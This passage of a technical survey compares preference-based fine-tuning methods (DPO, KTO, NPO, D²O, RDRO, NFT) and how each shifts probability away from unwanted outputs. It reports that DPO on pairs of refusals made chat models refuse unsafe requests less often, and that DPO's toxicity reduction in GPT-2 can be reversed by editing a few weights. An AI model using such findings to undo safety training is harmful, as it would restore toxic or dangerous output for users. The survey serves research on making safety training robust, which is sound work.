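| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The drop in the bottom row is the biggest but harmless, because the model still outputs yes. In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one word over a near-synonym made it more likely to output something that means nearly the opposite.

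This can't happen if the model can adjust every logit separately. For a pair of single tokens, the softmax total cancels from the margin, so the update raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never", and the probability of "No" must rise. But a real network computes all its logits from one shared internal vector, which it multiplies by a separate vector for each token. DPO moves the shared vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and any token whose vector points that way gets a higher logit.

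In a simplified example, each token vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). No minus Never is (−0.5, −1). A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because subtracting the vectors of two similar words removes most of what they have in common, which here is negation, the meaning that matters. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which raises the logit of "No", so whether that logit rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

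For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score, called CHES, that measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two answers are. They add up the network's internal vectors over all positions of each answer, then take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They ranked the pairs in two public datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability the preferred answers lost. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in an earlier paper, did not predict this drop in probability.

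### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse dangerous requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

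After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The team trained the models only to refuse, so the drops were not the result of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO then penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another, much as it had penalised "Never". Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

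Plain labels might have worked better here than preference pairs. If each answer had been labelled good or bad, both refusals would have counted as good, and training would have penalised neither. The pair recorded only which refusal was better, a difference that hardly mattered.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in many uses of DPO. When a question is broad, the displaced probability can move to other acceptable answers. But a model can mainly either refuse an unsafe request or comply with it, so the probability that refusals lose goes largely to compliance.

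### The squeezing effect

The refusal experiment used answers that the models had written themselves. Many preference datasets instead contain answers written by people or other models. The model being trained would rarely produce these answers, and penalising them causes the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described.

Suppose a rejected reply reads "That question is stupid", and the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.01 after "That question is". The table shows repeated steps of gradient ascent with a step size of one.

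| Next word | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | .550 | .629 | .821 | .956 |
| quite | .280 | .245 | .128 | .032 |
| rather | .160 | .124 | .052 | .012 |
| stupid | .010 | .002 | .0001 | .000003 |

In the first step, the probability of "stupid" falls by less than 0.01, while that of "very" rises by 0.08. About 90% of that rise comes from "quite" and "rather", two harmless words that were not penalised. After five steps, the model writes "very" almost every time.

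Penalising a likely word has a different effect. If "very" were the rejected word, one step would lower its probability from .55 to .38 and raise the probability of all three other words. This is a reason to take rejected answers from the model itself.

DPO multiplies each of these pushes by β and the weight, whose product is 0.05 at the start. It therefore moves along the same path more slowly, and slows further as the margin grows, but this may not be slow enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected answer often stays large and noisy because the weight fails to suppress it. The paper attributes squeezing to this unregulated gradient, not to preference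 training as such.

Ren and Sutherland examined where the lost probability went in real training runs. During DPO on a fixed dataset, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers and rephrased versions of them. But when they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer, the log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90.

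The model's top choices needn't form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence explains why models repeat phrases after long DPO training. If so, DPO, which is meant to suppress bad text, can cause the same repetition that the unlikelihood loss was invented to fix. A full training run is more complicated than the table because positive and negative updates interact. For instance, according to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, DPO's negative updates restrain its positive ones early in training, and later the positive updates restrain the negative ones.

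### Does DPO remove toxicity or avoid it?

A model may keep the ability to produce an output that DPO has suppressed. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined this in GPT-2 medium. Each layer has 4,096 units. When the model's internal state matches a unit's pattern, the unit adds its own fixed vector to the state, which makes some words more likely and others less.

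To find the units involved in toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, using a dataset of about 560,000 labelled comments. They then selected the 128 units whose vectors best matched the direction the classifier had learned. Some of these units promoted swear words, and others promoted words such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting a single unit's vector from the model's final state lowered the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from .453 to .305, which is decent evidence that the vector contributes to toxic text.

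The DPO training data were 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation without steering and the rejected one while another program steered it towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | .453 | 21.7 | .193 |
| After DPO | .208 | 23.3 | .195 |
| After DPO and a small edit to the weights | .458 | 23.3 | .195 |

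DPO cut toxicity by more than half and modestly increased perplexity. The toxic units' vectors remained almost unchanged, but the units responded less strongly. Tiny adjustments across many units in earlier layers added up to a shift in the internal state, so it mostly no longer matched the patterns that trigger the toxic units. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

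As a check, they edited a few vectors so that the toxic units responded more easily again. Toxicity returned to its original level without retraining, as the bottom row shows. For a company that keeps its weights private, a bypass may be good enough as long as no prompt gets around it. Anyone with the weights can undo it, and Quark's reward tokens have the same weakness.

The study covers one small model from 2019 and one training method. Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate tends to leave parameters nearly unchanged whatever the loss. Lee and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on unlikelihood training or SFT, so the bypass may not be specific to DPO. They suspect that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spread out. But in DPO that penalty exists only in the derivation, and the reference model affects the gradient only through the weight on each pair, so this explanation needs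 a direct test.

### Repairs

When the goal is to suppress harmful output, the fix with the best evidence is to remove pairs whose two answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on this set raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals began to fall again when more were kept. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers.

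A simpler fix, which several teams had proposed, is to add an ordinary likelihood term on the preferred answer, so that the loss depends on that answer's probability as well as on the gap. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled answers caused no displacement. These answers came from many different models and were clearly different from each other, which worked better for this purpose than nearly identical answers from the model itself.

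Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer penalises something improbable. Other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the model's top choices gained it more slowly. The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred the result to that of the usual procedure.

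| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model starts out slightly worse, as expected after training on worse answers, and ends up better. The size of the improvement is unclear because the judges disagree by up to 14 points. The method suits pairs in which both answers are reasonable. It seems risky when the rejected answers are dangerous, because the model first learns to produce them.

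Collecting new pairs from the current model is a popular way to avoid improbable rejected answers. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared such on-policy pairs with existing ones from the UltraFeedback dataset, using the same reward model to judge both. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of DPO.

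| Starting model | Before DPO | Existing pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

On-policy pairs improved Llama three times as much as existing pairs did, but improved Zephyr less than half as much. The changes for Phi-2 are small enough to be mostly chance. Sun and colleagues argue that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer in general, and benefits from its own answers only once these are good. Consistent with this account, after a first round on existing pairs, Zephyr reached 33.3% with a second round on its own answers and 23.8% with a second round on existing pairs.

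These results concern the quality of answers, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure where the probability went. The results and the refusal experiment, which was entirely on-policy, together suggest that on-policy sampling deals with improbable rejected answers but not with pairs that are too alike.

Researchers have also changed the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts a technique that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher, which favours solutions that still work after small changes to the parameters. Like Ren and Sutherland, it analyses a simple classifier with fixed internal features in place of the language model, and the squeezing effect still appears. But with fixed features, the shared vector can't move as it did when "Yes" gained from a comparison of "No" and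 "Never", so the analysis covers only one of the two ways in which DPO loses probability.

A more selective remedy works on individual tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update. Deng and colleagues use a similar method to spare the useful words in wrong mathematics answers.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, rewrite the loss. They drop the reference model and add up three terms:

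1. A likelihood term on the preferred answer keeps its probability from falling.
2. A penalty applies when a token of the *rejected* answer becomes too improbable. With their settings, and before averaging over the answer, it is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 2.1 for one with a probability of 0.01.
3. A margin term pushes the two answers apart and drops to zero once the preferred answer's log-probability is 1.5 above the other's.

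The penalty on improbable rejected tokens addresses squeezing because it opposes the updates that do the most damage in the table for "stupid". Afanasyev and Iov report that SLIME outperformed DPO and SimPO, another pairwise method without a reference model, on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and used one fixed setting for each method. Both benchmarks grade general helpfulness, so a more fluent model would score well even if it still produced unwanted text.

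The design has a drawback for suppression. Once the log-probability difference exceeds 1.5, where the preferred answer is about 4.5 times as likely as the rejected one, the margin term stops pushing the rejected answer down and the penalty pushes its tokens back up. This makes sense when the rejected answer is a slightly clumsy summary full of useful words, but a developer would want an insult or a set of dangerous instructions to be far rarer than that.

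## Unpaired negative examples with a reference model: KTO and NPO

DPO needs a pair of answers because the term β log Z(x) in its implied reward cancels only when training subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead subtracts the average reward over the model's possible answers to the prompt. This also cancels the term, so KTO needs only one answer, labeled good or bad.

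KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and typically feel a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain.

### The KTO loss

Let R be the log-ratio of an answer, log[p(y)/p_ref(y)], which is its gain in log-probability over the reference model. The loss for each kind of answer is

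- good answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(R − z₀))]
- bad answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − R))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the trained model.

Sampling those answers during training would be slow, so the software roughly estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt. If the batch contains a tax question and a request for a poem, it computes the log-ratio of the poem's probability as a reply to the tax question under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. It then averages these log-ratios and uses the result as z₀ for the whole batch, or zero if the average is negative. Because the estimate mixes prompts, Z(x) cancels only approximately.

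Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that if training raises a good answer's probability in a crude way that also raises the reference point z₀, the loss doesn't fall. But training treats z₀ as a constant, so no gradient lowers it. It only changes the strength of the updates. With a higher z₀, the updates that make good answers more likely stay strong for longer, and the updates that make bad answers less likely fade sooner.

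With β at 0.1, λ_U at 1 and z₀ at 0, KTO lowers the log-probability of a rude reply with a strength of β × s × (1 − s), where s is σ(β(R − z₀)). The strength starts at 0.025, half that of DPO's first update on a rejected answer. It is 0.020 once the reply's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.0007 after a fall of 50. The update weakens sooner if z₀ rises. With z₀ at 10, the strength after a fall of 30 is 0.0018 instead of 0.0045.

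Training on a negative example pushes down the probability of every token in the reply, including harmless ones, and KTO has to rely on good answers to other prompts to keep those harmless tokens likely.

The push also fades if the rude reply becomes much more likely, and it is as weak after a rise of 30 as after a fall of 30. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful, because an answer that is so hard to train away may have the wrong label. But it is a risk when the goal is to suppress unwanted text, since training would do little to suppress an insult that had become much more likely.

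*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends choosing the weights so that good answers count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as bad ones in total. With ten bad answers for every good one, the weight on each bad answer (λ_U) would be 1 and the weight on each good answer (λ_D) would be between 10 and 15. This is the reverse of loss aversion in prospect theory, where losses count for more than gains. The paper suggests that preventing toxicity may call for more weight on the bad answers, but doesn't test this.

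### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues used three public preference datasets to train Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. DPO used the pairs, while KTO used the same answers as separate labelled examples. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those SFT would have used as targets.

After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without SFT, they still didn't differ significantly on Pythia, but KTO was ahead on all three Llama models, and its lead was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models that skipped SFT tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation.

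A second experiment trained the SFT version of Zephyr-7B for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests harder reasoning, and TydiQA tests question answering.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
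| KTO, z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

The row with one answer per prompt is the most relevant to unpaired feedback. Its training data contains no pairs and is half the size, yet KTO keeps most of its lead over DPO and no longer scores below DPO on TydiQA.

The row with DPO's curve uses the loss −log σ instead of 1 − σ, so the push on a bad answer no longer fades as the answer becomes more likely. All four scores in this row are within 2.5 points of DPO's, so splitting the pairs seems to have done little harm, and KTO's advantage seems to come from the shape of its curve.

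The linear version amounts to likelihood training on good answers and gradient ascent on bad ones. Its BBH score fell to 6.1, but its GSM8K score stayed above SFT's.

KTO's advantage over DPO was clearer with human judges than with GPT-4. With Mistral-7B trained on OpenAssistant, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the SFT targets 72.9% of the time and DPO's answers to the SFT targets 62.1% of the time, a significant difference on 214 comparisons each. GPT-4's figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. When KTO was trained with one answer per prompt, which left it with 72% less data, it scored 63.1% with GPT-4 as the judge.

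Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B, which left most bad answers without a better counterpart. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. But the team raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, so the remaining good answers still had more total weight than the bad ones. The result shows that KTO can work with few good answers, but not that it can work without any.

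### Control tokens against pairwise training

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared control tokens with DPO by testing both DPO and conditional SFT, which used a good and a bad token, on the same Pythia and Llama models. Korbak and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

DPO matched or beat conditional SFT at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. In smaller models, no method improved much on plain SFT. No model trained with conditional SFT won half of its comparisons with the SFT targets, but the two largest Llama models trained with DPO did.

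The same experiment included a version of PPO that trains on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. Like conditional SFT, it uses only labels, yet it performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. The lack of pairs therefore can't explain most of conditional SFT's deficit. A more likely cause is that it never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

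The test put conditioning at a disadvantage in one respect, because it used a fixed dataset and a single round of training, while Quark's results depended on repeatedly sampling and labelling new text.

### Why KTO might beat DPO

One of the two explanations Ethayarajh and colleagues offer is that DPO fits people's choices between answers, while KTO is meant to maximize how much people value each answer. They prove that two reward functions can predict identical choices but different values, so fitting the choices doesn't determine the values. The proof shows that the two goals differ, but not that KTO's curve measures value correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge the monetary gambles that Kahneman and Tversky studied.

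The other explanation is that KTO handles noisy and contradictory feedback better. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times as likely as A, the trained model would still make B more likely than A. By contrast, a KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of A relative to B.

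This compares DPO's final result with the direction of a single KTO step. DPO's first step also favours A. Unlike DPO, KTO has no stopping point, so it keeps moving towards the majority's choice even when the majority is small. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this may be unfair to minorities.

Because the push fades for difficult examples as well as mislabelled ones, KTO may fail to learn from correct labels that matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more training as a remedy. They expect DPO to do better when the preference data contain little noise or contradiction.

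### Density-ratio objectives

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) introduced DDRO, which needs no theory of how people choose. It estimates how much more common each answer is among the bad examples than among the good ones. In theory, DDRO is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data the model converges to the distribution of answers that annotators label good. On paired datasets, its results were comparable to DPO's or better.

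The estimated ratio can grow without limit. If a set of dangerous instructions appears among the bad answers but never among the good ones, its true ratio is infinite. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that DDRO therefore needs an extra function around its loss to prevent gradient spikes, and that the guarantee no longer holds for the altered loss.

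RDRO compares the good answers with a mixture of good and bad ones. It assumes that the reference model's answers are good with a fixed probability α. If α is 0.5, no answer can be more than twice as common among the good answers as in the mixture. So training raises a good answer's probability until it reaches 1/α times its probability under the reference model.

A bad answer gets a downward push of (1 − α) × σ(R). With α at 0.5, the push starts at 0.25 and shrinks to 0.003 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 5, when the answer is about 150 times less likely than at the start. At that point, KTO with β at 0.1 would still push at 94% of its initial strength.

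Under the mixture assumption, RDRO has the same target as exact reward conditioning. It can approach that target more directly, but the target still contains the labeller's mistakes. The assumption is doubtful because a model answers some prompts well far more often than others. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that changing α had little effect on the results.

The comparison used two datasets. The first has one labelled answer per prompt. The second consists of preference pairs split into separate examples, though DPO used the pairs intact. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

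| Data and training | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Single answers, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| Single answers, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Whole pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

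RDRO's advantage over the other unpaired methods is clearest on single answers with the Llama models. Preference pairs helped the Qwen models a lot. DPO beat KTO on three of the four models, which weakens the earlier claim that KTO matches or exceeds DPO.

KTO may have been at a disadvantage, though, because Takahashi and colleagues trained every model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the starting rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. AlpacaEval measures how useful the answers are, so these figures don't show how well the methods suppress harmful ones.

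### Training on bad examples alone

The methods so far train on good answers as well as bad ones. In machine unlearning, developers often have only the text they want removed, such as private details or a copyrighted book that a model has memorised. Retraining without that text is usually too expensive, so many teams used gradient ascent on the text instead.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the DPO loss and deleted the preferred answer. With R again as the log-ratio of the bad answer, the NPO loss is

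−(2/β) × log σ(−βR) = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(βR))

The derivative of log(1 + exp(βR)) with respect to R is β × σ(βR). Multiplying by 2/β gives 2σ(βR), so the gradient of the loss is

2σ(βR) × ∇log p(y)

Gradient ascent on bad text uses the gradient ∇log p(y) with a constant weight of 1. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The table uses β = 0.1 and, for KTO, z₀ = 0. The KTO column shows the gradient's weight as a fraction of its initial value.

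| Change in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| 0 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −30 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

Suppose a step of weight 1 lowers the log-probability by 1. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000 and NPO by about 53. After 2,000 steps, the totals are 2,000 and about 60. Zhang and colleagues prove this pattern for a simple classifier, where the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

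The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Unlikelihood training also pushes less as a token becomes less likely, but the strength of its push depends on the token's absolute probability. That wouldn't work for a whole answer, because even an answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the penalty −log(1 − p) on the whole answer would have almost no gradient. NPO's push depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen relative to the reference model, so it can start at full strength on an answer of any length.

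However, NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. Within the answer, its gradient on the logits is still largest for the least likely tokens, as in gradient ascent, and it does not distinguish a private address from the grammatical words around it.

### Forgetting invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. For comparison, they trained another model only on the authors the first model was supposed to remember.

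They measure forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models' outputs, and count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is lenient because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. A separate utility score measures performance on the remaining authors and general knowledge.

Gradient ascent collapsed as training continued. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, its forgetting score peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. With 5% or 10%, the score never reached 0.05 before dropping to a tiny fraction of that. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, the utility score quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. A developer could stop training early, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

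NPO reached a plateau and stayed there. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary likelihood training on the remaining authors did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues also tried KTO and DPO, which fell short in both cases.

The likelihood term became more important as the share of authors to forget grew. At 50%, the combined method's forgetting score was only about 0.001 with its original settings. Giving the likelihood term five times the weight of the NPO term raised the forgetting score above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. With a weight of 12, the method also exceeded both thresholds when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

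As expected, training on the remaining authors preserved utility. Up to a point, it also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model to keep the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then answers fluently but with false details. Unlearning requires this here, because a model that had never read about an author would also invent something. In a chatbot, however, the false details would also be unwanted.

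### Contrasting bad answers with the model's own

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used bad examples for safety training. They argue that human labels identify harmful answers more reliably than acceptable ones. They also found that a noticeable share of the preferred answers in safety datasets is toxic, and DPO would make those answers more likely.

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O) keeps the form of the DPO loss and the human labels for bad answers, but replaces the preferred answer's log-ratio with the average over 11 answers that the model wrote itself. If one of them is harmful, the other ten dilute its effect. This requires a lot of extra sampling, most of it done before training.

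They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. One reward model scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and another scored helpfulness. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answer beat Alpaca's.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO-style loss on bad answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
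| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, with the model's own answers as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D²O reduced harmfulness most. Two human raters who compared it with Alpaca and a DPO model on 200 prompts also found it the least harmful. Like most of the other methods, it made the answers less helpful. The two reward models were trained on the same family of safety data as D²O, but a general reward model trained on other data also rated D²O's answers above Alpaca's.

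The NPO-style loss did about as well as DPO on human pairs, so the human-labelled good answers added very little here. Gradient ascent apparently changed the model very little, although Duan and colleagues say it caused catastrophic unlearning. Harmfulness hardly changed, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 38.63%, compared with Alpaca's 38.61%.

The bottom row qualifies the claim that D²O learns from bad examples alone. When sampling the model's own answers, Duan and colleagues added instructions to behave morally. Without these instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09. Nobody labelled the samples as good, but the instructions supplied much of the information such labels would have.

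### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, cites KTO, NPO and D²O in support of a general theory. Cheng argues that the qualities that make one answer better than another depend on who is asking and why, and that they affect each other, so no list of comparisons can capture them fully. Prohibitions, in Cheng's view, are separate, checkable and finite in number. Each one removes some possible answers without restoring any that earlier ones removed, so with enough prohibitions nearly everything left is acceptable.

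Cheng presents no new experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples. He proposes teaching safety, accuracy and consistency through prohibitions, and using preferences for the rest.

The argument about removing answers works for a list of rules but not for gradient descent, which can shift probability from one answer to others that an earlier penalty had suppressed. Razin and colleagues' models even refused less after training on pairs in which both answers were refusals.

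Prohibitions can also depend on context. "I love running" is a contradiction only if the speaker has said the opposite.

KTO supports the theory less than Cheng suggests. Its default weights for good and bad answers are equal, and the recommended ones favour good answers, whereas Cheng argues that KTO's weights are loss-averse and reflect the greater information in negative feedback. In the Zephyr experiment, halving the weight on good answers lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it lowered the score to 45.3.

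In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. Trained on good and bad answers, the model beat its starting version in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset. When they removed some of the good or the bad answers, they found that this method also benefited more from the good ones. But these tests mostly measure helpfulness and reasoning, where Cheng expects positive examples to matter.

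The evidence on harmful output is closer to his view. Training only by penalising wrong mathematical answers can also work if the model is already good at mathematics. But NPO worked best when combined with likelihood training on text to keep, and D²O depended on answers written under moral instructions. Training on bad examples seems to work when something else preserves or supplies acceptable behaviour.

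Duan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for dividing the work as Cheng proposes. They trained another small model, Phi-3-mini, with D²O, then repeated the training with better positive examples selected by GPT-4o. Harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

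## Negative-aware fine-tuning on a model's own wrong answers

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a likelihood objective to train a model on its own wrong answers to mathematics problems, which filtering would discard. Developers therefore don't have to supply the bad examples themselves, as they do with NPO, where they must first provide the text they want removed.

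### Deriving the loss

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. The right one, A, has a probability of 0.25, and two wrong ones, B and C, have 0.45 and 0.30. The success rate r is therefore 0.25. Among the right answers, A has a probability of 1. Among the wrong answers, B has 0.6 and C has 0.4. Mixing these two distributions in the proportions 0.25 and 0.75 gives back the original model, and the same holds for any question:

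p_old = r × p_right + (1 − r) × p_wrong

The aim of training is to reach p_right, the distribution of the old model's correct answers. Filtering does this by fitting a model to those answers. NFT also rearranges the equation:

p_wrong = (p_old − r × p_right) / (1 − r)

The software saves the old model's probabilities as that model generates the answers, and it estimates r from the share of right answers among several attempts. NFT uses the model it is training as p_right. The formula then defines a second model for wrong answers, which has no parameters of its own, so it can only be changed by changing the model being trained.

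Suppose training has so far moved A, B and C to 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. By the formula, the wrong-answer model gives them 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. But A never occurs among the wrong answers, so likelihood training on those answers raises B towards 0.6 and C towards 0.4 in the wrong-answer model. This can only happen if B and C fall in the model being trained, until A has all the probability. Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on wrong answers alone would reach p_right.

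In theory, NFT has the same target as filtering, so the bad answers, like Quark's lower quantiles, can help only because real data and networks are limited.

The software works with the ratio R, an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Dividing the formula by p_old gives the matching ratio for the wrong-answer model:

(1 − rR) / (1 − r)

If the success rate is 0.25 and a wrong answer has become 20% more likely, R is 1.2 and the wrong-answer model's ratio is (1 − 0.3)/0.75, or about 0.93. That model gives the answer about 7% less probability than it did at the start, and the loss is −log 0.93, or about 0.07. If the answer had instead become 20% less likely, the ratio would be about 1.07 and the loss about −0.06.

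Apart from a constant, the loss on a wrong answer is −log(1 − rR), which is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), with rR in place of p. The same substitution relates the gradients. Unlikelihood training lowers a token's log-probability with a weight of p/(1 − p), and NFT lowers an answer's with a weight of rR/(1 − rR). Both weights shrink as the bad output becomes less likely, and both losses have a lower bound. Because R is measured relative to the old model, it starts at 1, so NFT's weight on a long answer starts at r/(1 − r), here 0.33, however improbable the answer was.

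That starting weight is 0.11 for a question the model usually gets wrong (r = 0.1) and 9 for one it usually gets right (r = 0.9), so a wrong answer to an easy question counts far more than a wrong answer to a hard one.

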